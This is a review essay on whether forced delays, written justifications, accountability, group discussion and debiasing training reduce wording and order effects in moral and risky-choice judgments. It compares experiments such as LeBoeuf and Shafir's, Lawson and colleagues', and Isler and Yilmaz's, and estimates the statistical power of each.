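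Guo and colleagues mention a similar pattern in consumer choice. In the attraction effect, adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes that original option more popular. The effect grows when people deliberate, presumably because they need time to compare the options.

Diederich and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the time limits were so different. One second may allow only an intuitive response, whereas a minute and a half gives people time to think further about what they have read. If so, the framing effect might shrink over the first few seconds and grow later. Roberts and colleagues point to the materials instead. Time pressure enlarged framing effects in experiments that used pictures such as pie charts, and reduced them in experiments that relied more on text. With a long text, a deadline may cause people to skim past the words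 that differ between versions.

The two explanations are hard to separate because the experiments with very short limits used pictures and those with long limits used text. Either way, the older experiments are closer to a typical moral survey, in which people read a paragraph and take most of a minute to answer.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment covers a similar range of times, with medians of 45 and 77 seconds on the first wording problem. Their null result counts against either a large increase or a large reduction in the frame gap over that period, though the instructions to consider other wordings might have offset some growth.

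Their results also show that we can't extend the simple model from seconds to minutes. With the values that fit Guo and colleagues' first experiment, the model predicts a gap of only about 4 points after 45 seconds, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a gap of 42 points. One possible reason is that people stop accumulating evidence once their preference is strong enough. Most full versions of these models include such a threshold. A person who reaches it after ten seconds will give the same answer after waiting another 15 seconds, unless something prompts them to reconsider. This would explain how a deadline could increase framing effects while a delay doesn't change them, but none of these experiments tested this explanation on written moral cases.

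### An experiment with fast, control and slow conditions

An experiment needs three groups to separate the effect of hurrying from that of extra time. *Framing, Fast and Slow*, a research poster by Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, reports such an experiment with 1,846 participants. The researchers assigned people to answer fast, slowly or without any manipulation of speed. Each person answered both wordings of 12 problems over two sessions at least 24 hours apart.

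The experiment also varied how people saw the two wordings of each problem. In the "opaque" condition, they answered one wording of every problem on the first day and the other on the second. In the "transparent" condition, they saw both wordings of half the problems side by side on each day. The experiment measured how consistently each person answered across the two wordings.

When the wordings came on separate days, people in the slow condition were more consistent than those in the fast condition (p = 0.013), but neither group differed significantly from the control group. When the wordings appeared together, the fast group was less consistent than the control group (p < 0.001), and the slow group was again no more consistent than the control group.

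Slowing people down produced no detectable benefit compared with the control group, which resembles people answering a survey normally. The poster's subtitle, "Deliberative thinking increases consistency across frames", is true when slow answers are compared with fast ones. Without the control group, the experiment could easily have led readers to recommend a delay.

The experiment was large enough for this null result to be informative. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 308 people. As a rough calculation, if each of a person's 12 answers about consistency is yes or no with even odds, a person's average has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Real differences between people would raise the standard error somewhat, but the experiment should still have been able to detect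 a difference of about 4 points in average consistency.

The experiment could have missed a smaller effect. A p-value of 0.013 means the fast and slow groups were about 2.5 standard errors apart. If the control group was halfway between them, it was only about 1.25 standard errors from each, which would not be significant. So slowing down might have helped slightly and hurrying might have hurt slightly. Lawson and colleagues give p-values but no frame gaps or average consistency scores, so we can't tell where the control group fell.

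Consistency is also different from insensitivity to wording. Someone who chooses at random, taking the sure programme half the time under each wording, is unaffected by the wording, but their two answers will match only half the time. If hurrying makes people more careless, it will lower consistency even if it leaves the frame gap unchanged. This is a particular problem when people answer on different days, so the difference between fast and slow is weaker evidence about framing than the gaps in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

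### Seeing both wordings together

People were more consistent overall when they saw both wordings at once. In a separate study, Lawson and colleagues tested whether this was because people noticed that the two descriptions were equivalent and worked out what they really preferred. They used problems with a sure and a risky option and varied which wording came first on the page. When the gain wording came first, more people chose the sure option under both wordings, which suggests that the first wording still influenced their choices.

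Lawson and colleagues conclude that people were anchored on the first wording they read. They answered it as they would have if they had seen it alone, then gave the same answer to the second. Their two answers were consistent, but some people would have given a different pair if they had read the other wording first. Showing both wordings therefore partly replaced a framing effect with an order effect.

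This is a problem for anyone who uses side-by-side wordings to find out what people think on reflection, because the designer still has to decide which wording to put first. Randomizing the order would at least let the designer measure how much it matters.

### People with higher CRT scores

Lawson and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and a numeracy test. People who scored higher on either test were more consistent (p < 0.001 for each), even when they saw the wordings on different days. High CRT scorers had a larger advantage when the wordings appeared together (p = 0.029), but the advantage of numerate people did not depend on how the wordings were presented.

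Reflective people are plausibly better at noticing that two descriptions match, and so benefit more from seeing both together. High scorers may also just take more care over their answers, which would make them more consistent on any kind of problem. Being reflective predicted consistency, but slowing people down did not improve it over the control condition.

### How far the results apply to moral judgments

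Most of this evidence is not about morality. Guo and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues used choices about money. Lawson and colleagues used 12 problems, two of each of six types, including decoy effects and the effects of stretching a rating scale. The one example they print asks how healthy a man is if he gets 80% of his calories from non-dessert foods or, in the other wording, 20% from desserts. The disease problem belongs to only one of the six types, a choice between sure and risky options worded as gains or losses. They found that the effects of speed varied somewhat between problems, so an average over all 12 could hide a benefit or harm for that type.

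The disease experiment by Diederich and colleagues is the best evidence that the effect of hurrying extends to choices about lives. Cutting the time limit from three seconds to one widened the gap between wordings by about 16 points for diseases, compared with 10 points for money under the same limits.

However, it is doubtful that their students were making moral judgments in the usual sense. They made hundreds of rapid choices between pie charts and saw the outcome after each one. Making the number of people affected 100 times larger changed the share choosing the risky programme by less than 2 percentage points. The students may have thought that only the proportion saved should matter, or they may have treated the task as another gambling game.

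It is also unclear whether moral judgment follows the sequence the accumulation model assumes. Diederich and colleagues cite a proposal by Baron and Gürçay that intuitive and deliberative processes build up at the same time, in which case the effect of a deadline depends on how quickly each one grows. *The Games We Play*, which reports two preregistered studies of 304 people, similarly explains the conflicting effects of time pressure on generous choices by saying that people look for different information in different situations, not that deliberation corrects a single automatic response.

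There is some reason to avoid very short deadlines for written moral cases, but these experiments provide little reason to add a delay. They provide even less reason to add one to reduce order effects, since none of them varied the order of two different moral cases such as Switch and Push.

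## Asking for reasons, in writing and in discussion

Unlike a forced delay, which only gives people time, a request for reasons gives them a task. The most thorough test of whether giving reasons makes people less sensitive to wording, by LeBoeuf and Shafir, found no benefit, although many psychologists had come to believe in one by the late 1990s. Two variants, listing the drawbacks of every option and talking to people who read the opposite wording, have done better.

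### How reasons could help, and how they could fail to

Giving reasons might bring unmentioned outcomes to mind, such as the 400 deaths implied by "200 people will be saved". Sieck and Yates (1997) similarly suggested that justifying a choice helps people see that there is more than one sensible reference point. Giving reasons might also make people anticipate criticism. Someone who expects to hear "but you are letting 400 people die" has a motive to look for a reply, and may change their choice if they can't find a good one.

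But people can also choose first and justify the choice afterwards. If they normally start thinking within the frame, they will also draw their reasons from it. Having to give reasons can even make choices worse. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite work by Wilson and Schooler in which people who had to give reasons made decisions that were further from experts' standards.

The effect of giving reasons may depend heavily on when people write them. Some experimenters ask for a choice and a rationale together, so people know from the start that they will have to explain themselves, but they can still choose before writing. Others ask for the rationale first, or have people first list the advantages and disadvantages of every option, which makes them write something against the option they favour. If the request comes as a surprise after the choice, the written reasons can't have influenced it, though they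 may still show how people understood the problem.

Wiegmann and colleagues' guess about justification suggests that asking for reasons would strengthen order effects. The experiments below don't test this because they all concern wording.

### The early experiments

Miller and Fagley (1991) gave people the disease problem and choices between gambles for money, worded as gains or as losses, and asked half of them for a rationale. Wording had a significant effect only on those not asked for one. LeBoeuf and Shafir found the results less convincing when they examined each problem separately. Two problems showed a framing effect when people gave no rationale, and another showed one only when people gave a rationale. Several others showed no framing effect in either condition, although earlier studies had documented some of these effects well. Those problems can't be used to test whether asking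 for a rationale removes framing effects, because the control group showed no effect to remove.

Takemura ran two experiments in Japan with different results. In 1994 he asked some people to write a justification for their choice in the disease problem and others only to choose. According to *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018), the framing effect disappeared among those who wrote a justification. But in his 1993 experiment, people who justified their answers still showed a 27-point gap between the frames. Chance could account for much of this difference. With 45 people per cell, a common size for older studies, two experiments measuring the same true gap will differ by 15 points or more about a third of the time.

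Sieck and Yates also found a smaller framing effect in the disease problem among people who had to justify their choice, but these people had to spend 50 minutes with the problem before choosing. The share choosing the sure programme still differed by 18 percentage points between the two wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that Sieck and Yates did not report whether this remaining gap was statistically reliable, and that the reduction was not uniform. They also suggest that spending 50 minutes might weaken the effect by distracting people from the original wording. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of a long wait.

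In two further studies, by Fagley and Miller (1987) and by Levin and Chapman (1990), all participants had to give reasons, and wording still affected their choices. Without a control group, these studies can't show whether giving reasons reduced the effect.

This was weak evidence for a general conclusion, but Stanovich and West wrote in 1998 that researchers had already shown that giving a rationale reduces framing effects. Others based new studies on the same assumption. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested it with more people and more problems.

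### LeBoeuf and Shafir's seven problems

In LeBoeuf and Shafir's first study, 365 Princeton undergraduates answered up to seven problems from the framing literature, each in one of two wordings. Half of the students were asked only which option they preferred. The other half also had to "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice" for every problem. Everyone then filled in the need for cognition questionnaire, and LeBoeuf and Shafir split them at the median into high and low scorers.

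Wording affected the answers to all seven problems (p < 0.001 for each).

| Problem | People | Answers under the two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 234 | 28% chose the risky programme ("saved"), 68% ("die") |
| A sure $400, or an even chance of $300 or $500 | 333 | 28% chose the gamble (gains), 57% (losses) |
| Surgery or radiation for cancer | 331 | 27% chose radiation (survival rates), 51% (mortality rates) |
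| Buying a $20 theatre ticket after a loss | 230 | 63% would buy (lost a ticket), 83% (lost a $20 bill) |
| Voting for one of two candidates, Frank or Carl | 363 | 39% chose Carl (Frank keeps the status quo), 57% (Carl does) |
| Fairness of a cut in real wages, on a four-point scale | 360 | 2.35 (as a pay cut), 2.79 (as a pay rise) |
| Whether poor families should get a larger tax allowance per child than rich ones, from −1 to 1 | 173 | −0.90 (as a surcharge), 0.45 (as a benefit) |

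LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that the versions of the ticket and candidate problems differ in slightly more than their description; for example, a lost ticket is not quite the same as a lost $20 bill.

For each problem, they tested four interactions: wording with reasons, wording with need for cognition, reasons with need for cognition, and all three together. One of these 28 tests was significant. Seven do not involve wording, so only 21 bear on the hypothesis. At the 5% level, about one of 21 would be significant by chance.

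The significant result was in the cancer problem, where giving reasons enlarged the framing effect (p < 0.02). LeBoeuf and Shafir report test statistics for the two conditions instead of percentages. If the groups were about equal in size, these statistics imply a framing effect of roughly 11 percentage points among students who gave no reasons and 37 among those who did. This single result is weak evidence that giving reasons increases framing effects and no evidence that it reduces them.

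The candidate problem produced a mixed pattern that fell just short of significance (p < 0.06). Giving reasons seemed to widen the gap for students low in need for cognition and narrow it for those high in it. Regardless of wording, 40% of students chose Carl when they had to give reasons, compared with 56% when they did not. So the students had not simply ignored the prompt, at least in this problem.

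### How much LeBoeuf and Shafir could have missed

No single problem had enough people to rule out a useful reduction in the frame gap, but averaging over the five problems with two-way choices lowers the standard error of the change in the gap to about 5 points. Together, the five problems gave an 80% chance of detecting an average reduction of about 14 points, roughly half of the 26-point average gap.

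The published results also limit how large the observed reduction can have been. Even if reasons had shrunk the gap in each of the other four problems by as much as they could without the result reaching p = 0.10, the average reduction, including the cancer problem, would have been only about 10 points. All four reductions are unlikely to have been that large, so the actual average was probably much smaller.

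LeBoeuf and Shafir came close to a more sensitive test. They gave each student a "personal framing score", the share of answers that went in the direction the wording favoured. Someone unaffected by wording would average 0.50, because chance decided which version they read. If the gap between two wordings is g, the expected score is 0.5 + g/2. The average score was 0.63, which implies a gap of 26 points and matches the average in the table. LeBoeuf and Shafir found no relationship between these scores and need for cognition (r = 0.02, 95% confidence interval about −0.08 to 0.12). Even at the lower limit, a student one standard deviation higher in need for cognition would have a gap only about 4 points smaller. They did not report how the scores of students who gave reasons compared with those of students who did not.

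The prompt was also undemanding. Students wrote a brief rationale partway through a one-hour packet of unrelated tasks, and nobody challenged what they wrote. The null result is good evidence that writing a line or two of explanation has no large benefit. It is weaker evidence about more demanding requests, such as asking people to argue against their own choice.

### Writing before choosing

Kim, Goldstein and colleagues (2005), in *Framing Effects in Younger and Older Adults*, compared ordinary choices with choices that people had to justify. Wording affected older adults more than younger ones in the ordinary condition, but the two age groups did not differ when people had to justify their choices. Thomas and Millar (2011), in *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults*, report that having to give their rationale before deciding reduced the older adults' framing effect.

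This result is mainly about age. Wording can come to affect two groups equally without ceasing to affect either, and finding a difference in only one condition does not test for an interaction. Still, the result is compatible with the idea that giving reasons helps people who would otherwise think little about a problem.

In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues, 2008), 102 undergraduates read three stories about choosing a medical treatment. Those in the debiasing condition had to do more than give a rationale: they listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the three stories, but the students who made lists showed none in those two.

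A list of this kind may work differently from a rationale because it makes people produce the other wording for themselves. Someone told that 90% of patients survive an operation has to find a disadvantage, and the obvious one is that 10% die. Someone told that 10% die has to find an advantage, and will probably write that 90% survive. A student who only has to explain a preference for surgery can write that 90% survive without mentioning the deaths. Almashat and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the contrast with LeBoeuf and Shafir's cancer problem, in which an ordinary rationale widened the gap.

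However, the experiment was small. If the students were evenly divided between two wordings and two conditions, each group had about 25 people. A gap between the wordings would then have needed to be at least about 27 points to be significant, and the change in the gap between conditions would have had a standard error of about 20 points. The lists could have removed the effect, or only reduced it from clearly detectable to just below detectable. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* still cites this experiment as evidence that the effect is smaller when people have to deliberate.

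A related study had less consistent results. In *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, Woodhead (2006) gave younger and older adults three scenarios about lung cancer treatment, with the odds presented in different formats. Some participants also completed a debiasing questionnaire. Among younger adults, wording affected choices in two formats without the questionnaire and in none with it. Among older adults, it affected choices in one format without the questionnaire and in two with it. Kim and colleagues found that older people seemed to gain the most, which would be hard to reconcile with a real benefit limited to younger people. Patterns like these easily arise by chance when small groups are compared by which effects reach significance.

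Thomas and Millar's own experiments suggest that what people think about may matter more than whether they explain their thinking. In the first, 120 older and 120 younger adults chose between sure and risky bets, and overall they took the risk in 49% of the loss problems and 38% of the gain problems. After every four choices, some multiplied sums of money by percentages taken from the problems, while others tried to recall the amounts they had started with. The framing effect was smaller among those who did the multiplication. They weren't asked for reasons, but they had practised the arithmetic that shows the options to be equal in value.

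In the second experiment, people told to "think like a scientist" showed a smaller framing effect than people told to follow their gut reactions. But no group was left to answer normally, so the instruction to follow gut reactions may have increased the framing effect. Comparing hurried people with slow ones has the same weakness. Both experiments used hypothetical money, and it is unclear what would correspond to multiplication in a moral case without probabilities.

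### What the reasons contain

In *From individual preference construction to group decisions* (Milch, Weber and colleagues, 2009), people wrote down their reasons after choosing, and the researchers coded what they wrote. The choice was a version of the disease problem in which West Nile virus threatens 600 students at Columbia University, with the outcomes worded as either students protected or students infected.

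Of the 54 people who answered this problem alone, 50% chose the risky programme under the gain wording and 80% under the loss wording. Everyone gave reasons, so the experiment can't show whether giving reasons reduced the gap, but a 30-point gap is about what one would expect without them.

People's reasons reflected the wording they read. Those who read the loss wording, about infections, mentioned illness or death 0.80 times on average and helping or saving 0.57 times. Those who read the gain wording, about protection, mentioned illness or death 0.25 times and helping or saving 1.13 times. This pattern is consistent with people accepting the description they are given and reasoning from it. If they had routinely translated the problem into the other wording, the two groups' reasons would have been more similar.

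Mentions of certainty predicted choices better than the wording did. This was clearest among the groups in the same experiment. Of the 22 groups that wrote nothing about certainty, 20 chose the risky programme, compared with three of the 12 that mentioned it. But the groups wrote their reasons after choosing, and a group that has just picked the sure programme will naturally mention that it is sure. A test of whether mentions of certainty explained the effect of wording on individuals' choices was not significant.

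### Expecting to answer to someone

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgment, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

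Other kinds of accountability can make judgment worse. People who know their audience's view tend to move towards it, which takes less effort than thinking the question through. People who have already committed to a position tend to look for arguments that support it. And when people are held accountable for how a decision turns out instead of how they made it, they may stick with a failing plan to avoid admitting a mistake.

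More careful thought doesn't help with every bias, either. Lerner and Tetlock argue that accountability reduces errors that come from paying too little attention to relevant information or to one's own reasoning. But it can increase errors that come from giving weight to irrelevant details or choosing whatever is easiest to defend. For example, in the attraction effect, people favor an option more when a clearly worse version of it is also available. Being better than that version is an easy reason to give, so people who expect to justify their choice show the effect more strongly.

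It isn't obvious which of these the disease problem resembles. If people overlook the 400 deaths, accountability should help. But a programme described as saving 200 people is also easy to defend, since nobody can blame the decision-maker for gambling with those lives. Under the other wording, the same programme means accepting 400 certain deaths, which is much harder to defend. People who worry about criticism might therefore follow the wording more closely. This could explain why justification prompts have sometimes seemed to reduce the framing effect and sometimes to enlarge it, but none of the experiments above varied the audience to test this.

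LeBoeuf and Shafir's prompt met some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Students saw the request for reasons along with the problem, and nothing told them which answer the researchers preferred. But they had no reason to expect anyone to question them, so a live audience would be a stronger test. Motivating people more seems not to be enough, since LeBoeuf and Shafir cite earlier studies in which incentives did not reduce framing effects.

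### Groups whose members read the same wording

Discussion gives people an audience and other people's ideas. Neale, Bazerman and colleagues (1986) had people answer several problems alone, including a version of the disease problem, and then reconsider them in groups with the wording unchanged. The framing effect was smaller in the groups. But when Paese, Bieser and Tubbs (1993) used their own version of the disease problem, groups whose members had already read the same wording alone showed a larger framing effect than individuals, at least under the gain wording.

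There are good reasons to expect either result. Suppose each person has some chance, q, of noticing that 200 saved means 400 dead, and that anyone who notices stops being influenced by the wording. If one person who notices can convince the whole group, a group of three will be influenced only if all three fail to notice, which has a probability of (1 − q)³. Milch and colleagues found a 30-point gap among individuals, which already includes one factor of 1 − q, so the gap in groups would be 30 × (1 − q)² points, or about 24 points if q is 10% and about 15 if q is 30%.

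If groups vote instead, the gap gets larger. When 80% of individuals favour the risky programme, a majority of three randomly chosen people will favour it 90% of the time, but when 50% of individuals favour it, a majority will do so only 50% of the time. Voting therefore turns a 30-point gap among individuals into a 40-point gap among groups without anyone changing their mind.

Milch and colleagues hoped to find the first pattern because they thought a member who noticed that the two wordings were equivalent could easily show this to the others. They recruited 34 groups of three people who already knew each other from student clubs or work. In 18 groups, the members first answered the West Nile problem alone and then as a group. The other 16 groups saw it for the first time together. All members of a group read the same wording.

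Ten of the 18 groups that read the gain wording chose the risky programme, compared with 13 of the 16 that read the loss wording. Milch and colleagues found that this gap of about 26 points was not significantly smaller than the 30-point gap for individuals. They also found no significant difference between groups whose members had thought about the problem beforehand and groups whose members had not.

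The result is weak evidence, because the gap for groups has a standard error of about 15 points. It is compatible with both the 15-point gap that persuasion could produce and the 40-point gap that voting could produce. Groups are expensive to recruit and each gives only one answer (34 answers from 102 people in this experiment), so group experiments are usually much less sensitive than you would expect from their number of participants.

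Discussion seems to have made people's reasons less dependent on the wording, but not their choices. When people who had answered alone wrote reasons again as a group, they mentioned helping or saving about equally often under both wordings (0.63 and 0.60 times). Alone, they had mentioned it twice as often under the gain wording. Yet 50% of these groups chose the risky programme under one wording and 80% under the other, the same shares as when the members answered alone.

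The groups also chose between a smaller cash prize that day and a larger one in three months. One version described this as delaying a payment and the other as bringing it forward. Among groups that had not considered the choice before, those offered a delay valued a dollar in a year at $0.94 today, while those offered earlier payment valued it at only $0.57. For individuals, the figures were $0.54 and $0.64, so wording affected the groups more, and in the opposite direction. The groups offered a delay also talked for longest, averaging about 7 minutes compared with about 3 for the others. This result comes from only about 15 groups and needs replication, but longer discussion was not associated with a smaller effect of wording.

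### Hearing the other wording

In another condition of the experiment by Paese and colleagues, people read one wording individually and then met in groups that received the opposite one. These groups showed a reduced framing effect. They discussed the problem just as the other groups did, but their members had seen both wordings.

James Druckman (2004) more directly separated the effect of discussion from that of reading the other wording, in an experiment that included the disease problem. Some people read one wording and answered alone. Others also read the problem reworded in the opposite way. A third set discussed it in groups whose members had all read the same wording, and a fourth in groups whose members had read different ones. Reading the opposite wording largely removed the framing effect without any discussion. Discussion in mixed groups also reduced it substantially, while discussion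 in same-wording groups reduced it less.

Druckman and Nelson, in *Framing and Deliberation*, found a similar contrast for political opinions about campaign finance reform. Conversations among people with conflicting perspectives eliminated the effect of the framing they had read, whereas conversations among people with the same perspective made no difference. However, they use "framing" to mean emphasis on different considerations. For example, describing a hate group's rally as a matter of free speech might lead people to judge it on that basis. An opposing description might raise public safety, which may really matter to the judgment, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily inconsistent. In the disease problem, by contrast, the other wording adds no new fact.

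These results suggest that much of the benefit of discussion comes from hearing the other description. LeBoeuf and Shafir also cite a 1988 study by McNeil and colleagues in which scenarios that combined information from both wordings weakened framing effects. They point out that such methods do not show what happens when people think more. Supplying the alternative wording can make people less affected by the original even if they think no harder.

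The two wordings may also cancel out without anyone resolving the conflict between them. LeBoeuf and Shafir compare people who know both descriptions to viewers of the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two orientations and never settles into one. People are drawn to each description in turn. If half of a group leans towards the sure programme and half towards the risky one, the average will no longer depend on the wording, but the group's decision may depend on who speaks first or argues best. Lawson and colleagues found that people anchor on whichever wording they read first, which gives some reason to worry about this.

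An experiment could separate these possibilities by independently varying whether people write reasons and whether they read the other wording. If writing reasons works by bringing the other wording to mind, it should add little for people who have already read that wording. If it helps people decide what to make of the two wordings, it should add most for people who have read both. The lists used by Almashat and colleagues would make a useful third condition, since people may write out the other wording unprompted when making them.

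For now, it seems important whether people are given another wording or, as in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, only invited to think of one. Druckman's mixed groups supplied the other wording by bringing together people who had read about 200 lives saved and people who had read about 400 deaths.

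## Whether the manipulations make people reflect at all

Most of the delays and requests for reasons described so far left framing effects about the same size. This counts against the hypothesis that more thought reduces framing effects only if people who waited or wrote reasons thought harder than the control group. A delay doesn't test the hypothesis if people spend it thinking about something else.

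### How to check for reflection

The easiest way to check whether people reflected is to measure their response time. Jimenez, Rodriguez-Lara and colleagues, in *Thinking fast, thinking badly*, found that people give wrong answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) faster than correct ones, so response time is some guide to reflection. But a forced delay lengthens response times even if people don't think during it. *Slower is not always better* (2017) concludes from the response times of 391 people that unwillingness to think hard plays only a limited role in wrong CRT answers.

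Asking people how much they reflected is also an unreliable way to check whether a manipulation worked. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) cites an experiment by Saribay and colleagues in which attempts to induce reflection changed how reflective people said they had been but not their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT).

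Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer are a better test. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The correct answer is 5p. A technique that makes people check their first answers should lead them to solve more of these puzzles than a control group does.

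### Comparing the techniques

Isler and colleagues randomly assigned 1,748 people in the UK to one of two control groups or one of five techniques: waiting 20 seconds before each answer, recalling a time when careful reasoning had worked out well, justifying each answer in writing, a short training in common biases, or the training and justification together. Everyone then answered four CRT-style puzzles that depend more on careful reading than on arithmetic. In one, people had to say what place they would be in after overtaking the runner in second place. The correct answer is second, though many people say first.

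Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, ran a larger comparison of eight techniques meant to make people more reflective and six meant to make them more intuitive, with 3,667 people. Their test had five questions, including the bat-and-ball problem. The table gives each reflection technique's effect as Cohen's d, and the average number of correct answers in the later study, where the control groups averaged 2.2 out of 5.

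| Technique | d, Isler and colleagues | d, Isler and Yilmaz | Correct out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-second delay | not tested | 0.01 | 2.2 |
| 20-second delay | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.3 |
| Recalling past reasoning | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.3 |
| Instruction to rely on reason | not tested | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| Payment for correct answers | not tested | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| Written justification | 0.47 | 0.19 | 2.5 |
| Short training | not tested | 0.31 | 2.7 |
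| Long training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 3.2 |

The first four had no detectable effect in either study, and the other four raised scores significantly. Training with justification had an effect of 0.54 in the earlier study, hardly more than training alone.

The 2020 result for delay was weak evidence because people could answer before the 20 seconds were up, and 45% did so at least once. The delay group spent an average of 91 seconds on the four puzzles, compared with 77 in a control group that had done the same writing task beforehand. Isler and Yilmaz made the wait compulsory and still found no measurable effect. But with about 200 people in the 20-second group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.19, so delay could still help as much as justification does.

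However, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024) report in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test* that a delay increased correct answers on the CRT among men but not women. A brief wait may help some people with some puzzles, but we can't assume that it has made people reflect.

Hurrying people had a much clearer effect. A five-second limit lowered scores by 0.46 and a ten-second limit by 0.38. Scores under the five-second limit and the 20-second delay differed by 0.48, and nearly all of that difference came from the limit. Isler and Yilmaz also had some people answer each question in a hurry and then reconsider for at least ten seconds. Their second answers were better than their first, but no better than the control group's.

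### What the training consists of

The long training begins with three questions that most people find tricky. One is "How many of each animal did Moses take on the ark?" (it was Noah). Another describes Jack, an introvert who writes computer programs. He was picked at random from a group of 5 engineers and 995 lawyers, and people are asked which he is more likely to be. The description suggests an engineer, but a lawyer is far more likely because almost everyone in the group is one. The last asks whether sharks or horses kill more people. After each question, people see the correct answer and an explanation of the bias. They then write four sentences about what they learned and read an instruction to rely on reflection in the next task. In the 2020 study, the training took about three minutes longer than a neutral writing task.

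The short version leaves out the detailed explanations and the writing. In the 2022 study, both versions also put a reminder to pause and reconsider beside every puzzle.

Testing people on trick questions after training them on trick questions can make the training look more effective than it is. Isler and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have improved test-taking ability instead of reflection. Someone who has just fallen for the Moses question will look for a catch in the next question. That helps with the bat-and-ball puzzle, which has a catch, but a single version of the disease problem doesn't have one. Neither study tested people on moral cases, so it is still unknown whether this training would reduce a framing effect.

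### How much reflection a framing experiment needs

The puzzle scores give a rough idea of how large a reduction in framing to expect even if the hypothesis is right. Suppose that the share of correct answers is the share of people who reflect, and that reflection completely removes the effect of wording. The frame gap then comes entirely from the people who don't reflect, and shrinks in proportion to their number:

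new gap = old gap × (1 − share reflecting with the technique) / (1 − share reflecting in the control condition)

In the 2022 study, 45% of answers were correct in the control groups, 51% with justification and 63% with the long training. If the gap between wordings or orders shrank in proportion to the share of wrong answers, a 40-point gap would fall to about 36 points with justification and about 27 with training. A 20-second delay would leave it above 39.

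Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 13 points, so on these assumptions it could have detected the effect of the long training but not the effect of justification. The assumptions are crude, since people can reflect and still get a puzzle wrong. But the calculation shows why a null result can be uninformative even with a large sample if the manipulation is weak.

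This evidence also changes how much weight to give the earlier null results. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked for a brief rationale, much like the request that raised puzzle scores in both studies. Their prompt probably made participants reflect somewhat more, though perhaps too little to shrink the gap noticeably. Schwitzgebel and Cushman required a 15-second wait, similar to the delays that failed, but their instructions were far more detailed, response times doubled, and some verdicts changed.

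### Waiting compared with writing

Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Delaying and Motivating Decisions in the (Bully) Dictator Game*, compared delay alone with delay spent writing out one's motives. They asked 1,022 Americans to choose how to divide 60 cents with a stranger. One group chose without restrictions, another had to wait 40 seconds first, and a third had to wait 40 seconds and write at least 40 characters explaining their choice before making it.

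In one version of the game the chooser started with all 60 cents, and in the other each person started with 30. The same divisions were available in both.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with written motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 31 seconds | 76 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Kept, starting with 60 cents | 36.1 cents | 35.3 cents | 33.6 cents |
| Kept, starting with 30 cents | 34.5 cents | 33.3 cents | 30.8 cents |

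The delay alone more than doubled the time people spent but did not significantly change how much they kept. Writing down a motive made people more generous when the money started out evenly split (p = 0.008 against no delay, p = 0.014 against the delay alone). When the chooser started with all the money, the three groups did not differ significantly. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that writing brings moral norms to mind. People may also have wanted to look good to whoever would read their explanation.

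The two versions of the game resemble two wordings of one problem, although who owns the money at the start may matter morally. People kept less when the money started evenly split than in the other version, by 1.6 cents when they chose freely and 2.8 cents when they wrote a motive. Writing shifted the choices, but the change in this gap has a standard error of about 2 cents, so there is no good evidence that the gap grew, and certainly none that it shrank.

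### Four philosophical cases

*On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of whether reflection changes people's answers to invented cases. Philosophers often judge a theory by their intuitions about such cases, but experiments have found that laypeople's intuitions vary with wording, order and culture. Some philosophers reply that only careful judgments count and that the experiments collected careless ones. Kneer and colleagues call this reply the reflection defence. They tested its assumption that reflection changes people's answers and brings them closer to the ones philosophers agree on.

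They used these cases:

- Clock: Wanda reads the time from a station clock that broke days ago but happens to be right. Most philosophers deny that she knows the time.
- Exam: Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, goes blank, and settles on the right year without conviction. Some participants said whether she knew the date, others whether she believed it. Most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it.
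- Film studio: an executive adopts a profitable policy after hearing that it will also make the films artistically better or, in the other version, worse. He doesn't care which. Participants rated whether he knew or believed that this would happen. Philosophers generally think the answer shouldn't depend on whether the change is for the better.
- Gödel: John has learned that Gödel proved a famous theorem, but Gödel stole it from his friend Schmidt. Nearly all philosophers think that when John says "Gödel" he means the thief.

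Kneer and colleagues compared a control condition with four reflection manipulations. The delay group had to wait 40 to 60 seconds and was advised to read slowly and think about variations of the case. Kneer and colleagues estimated that, for the later cases, this wait was twice as long as a leisurely reading takes. A second group expected double pay for the "right" answer, though everyone in the group received the money. A third group learned in advance that they would have to explain their answers in detail, and a fourth solved a simple maths puzzle first.

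| Experiment | People analysed | Differences between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clock | 179 | Not significant (p = 0.36) |
| 2. Clock, with control, pay and reasons only | 264 | Significant, away from philosophers' answer (p = 0.017) |
| 3. Exam | 385 | Not significant (p = 0.86) |
| 4. Film studio | 701 | Not significant (p = 0.85) |
| 5. Gödel | 274 | Not significant (p = 0.28) |

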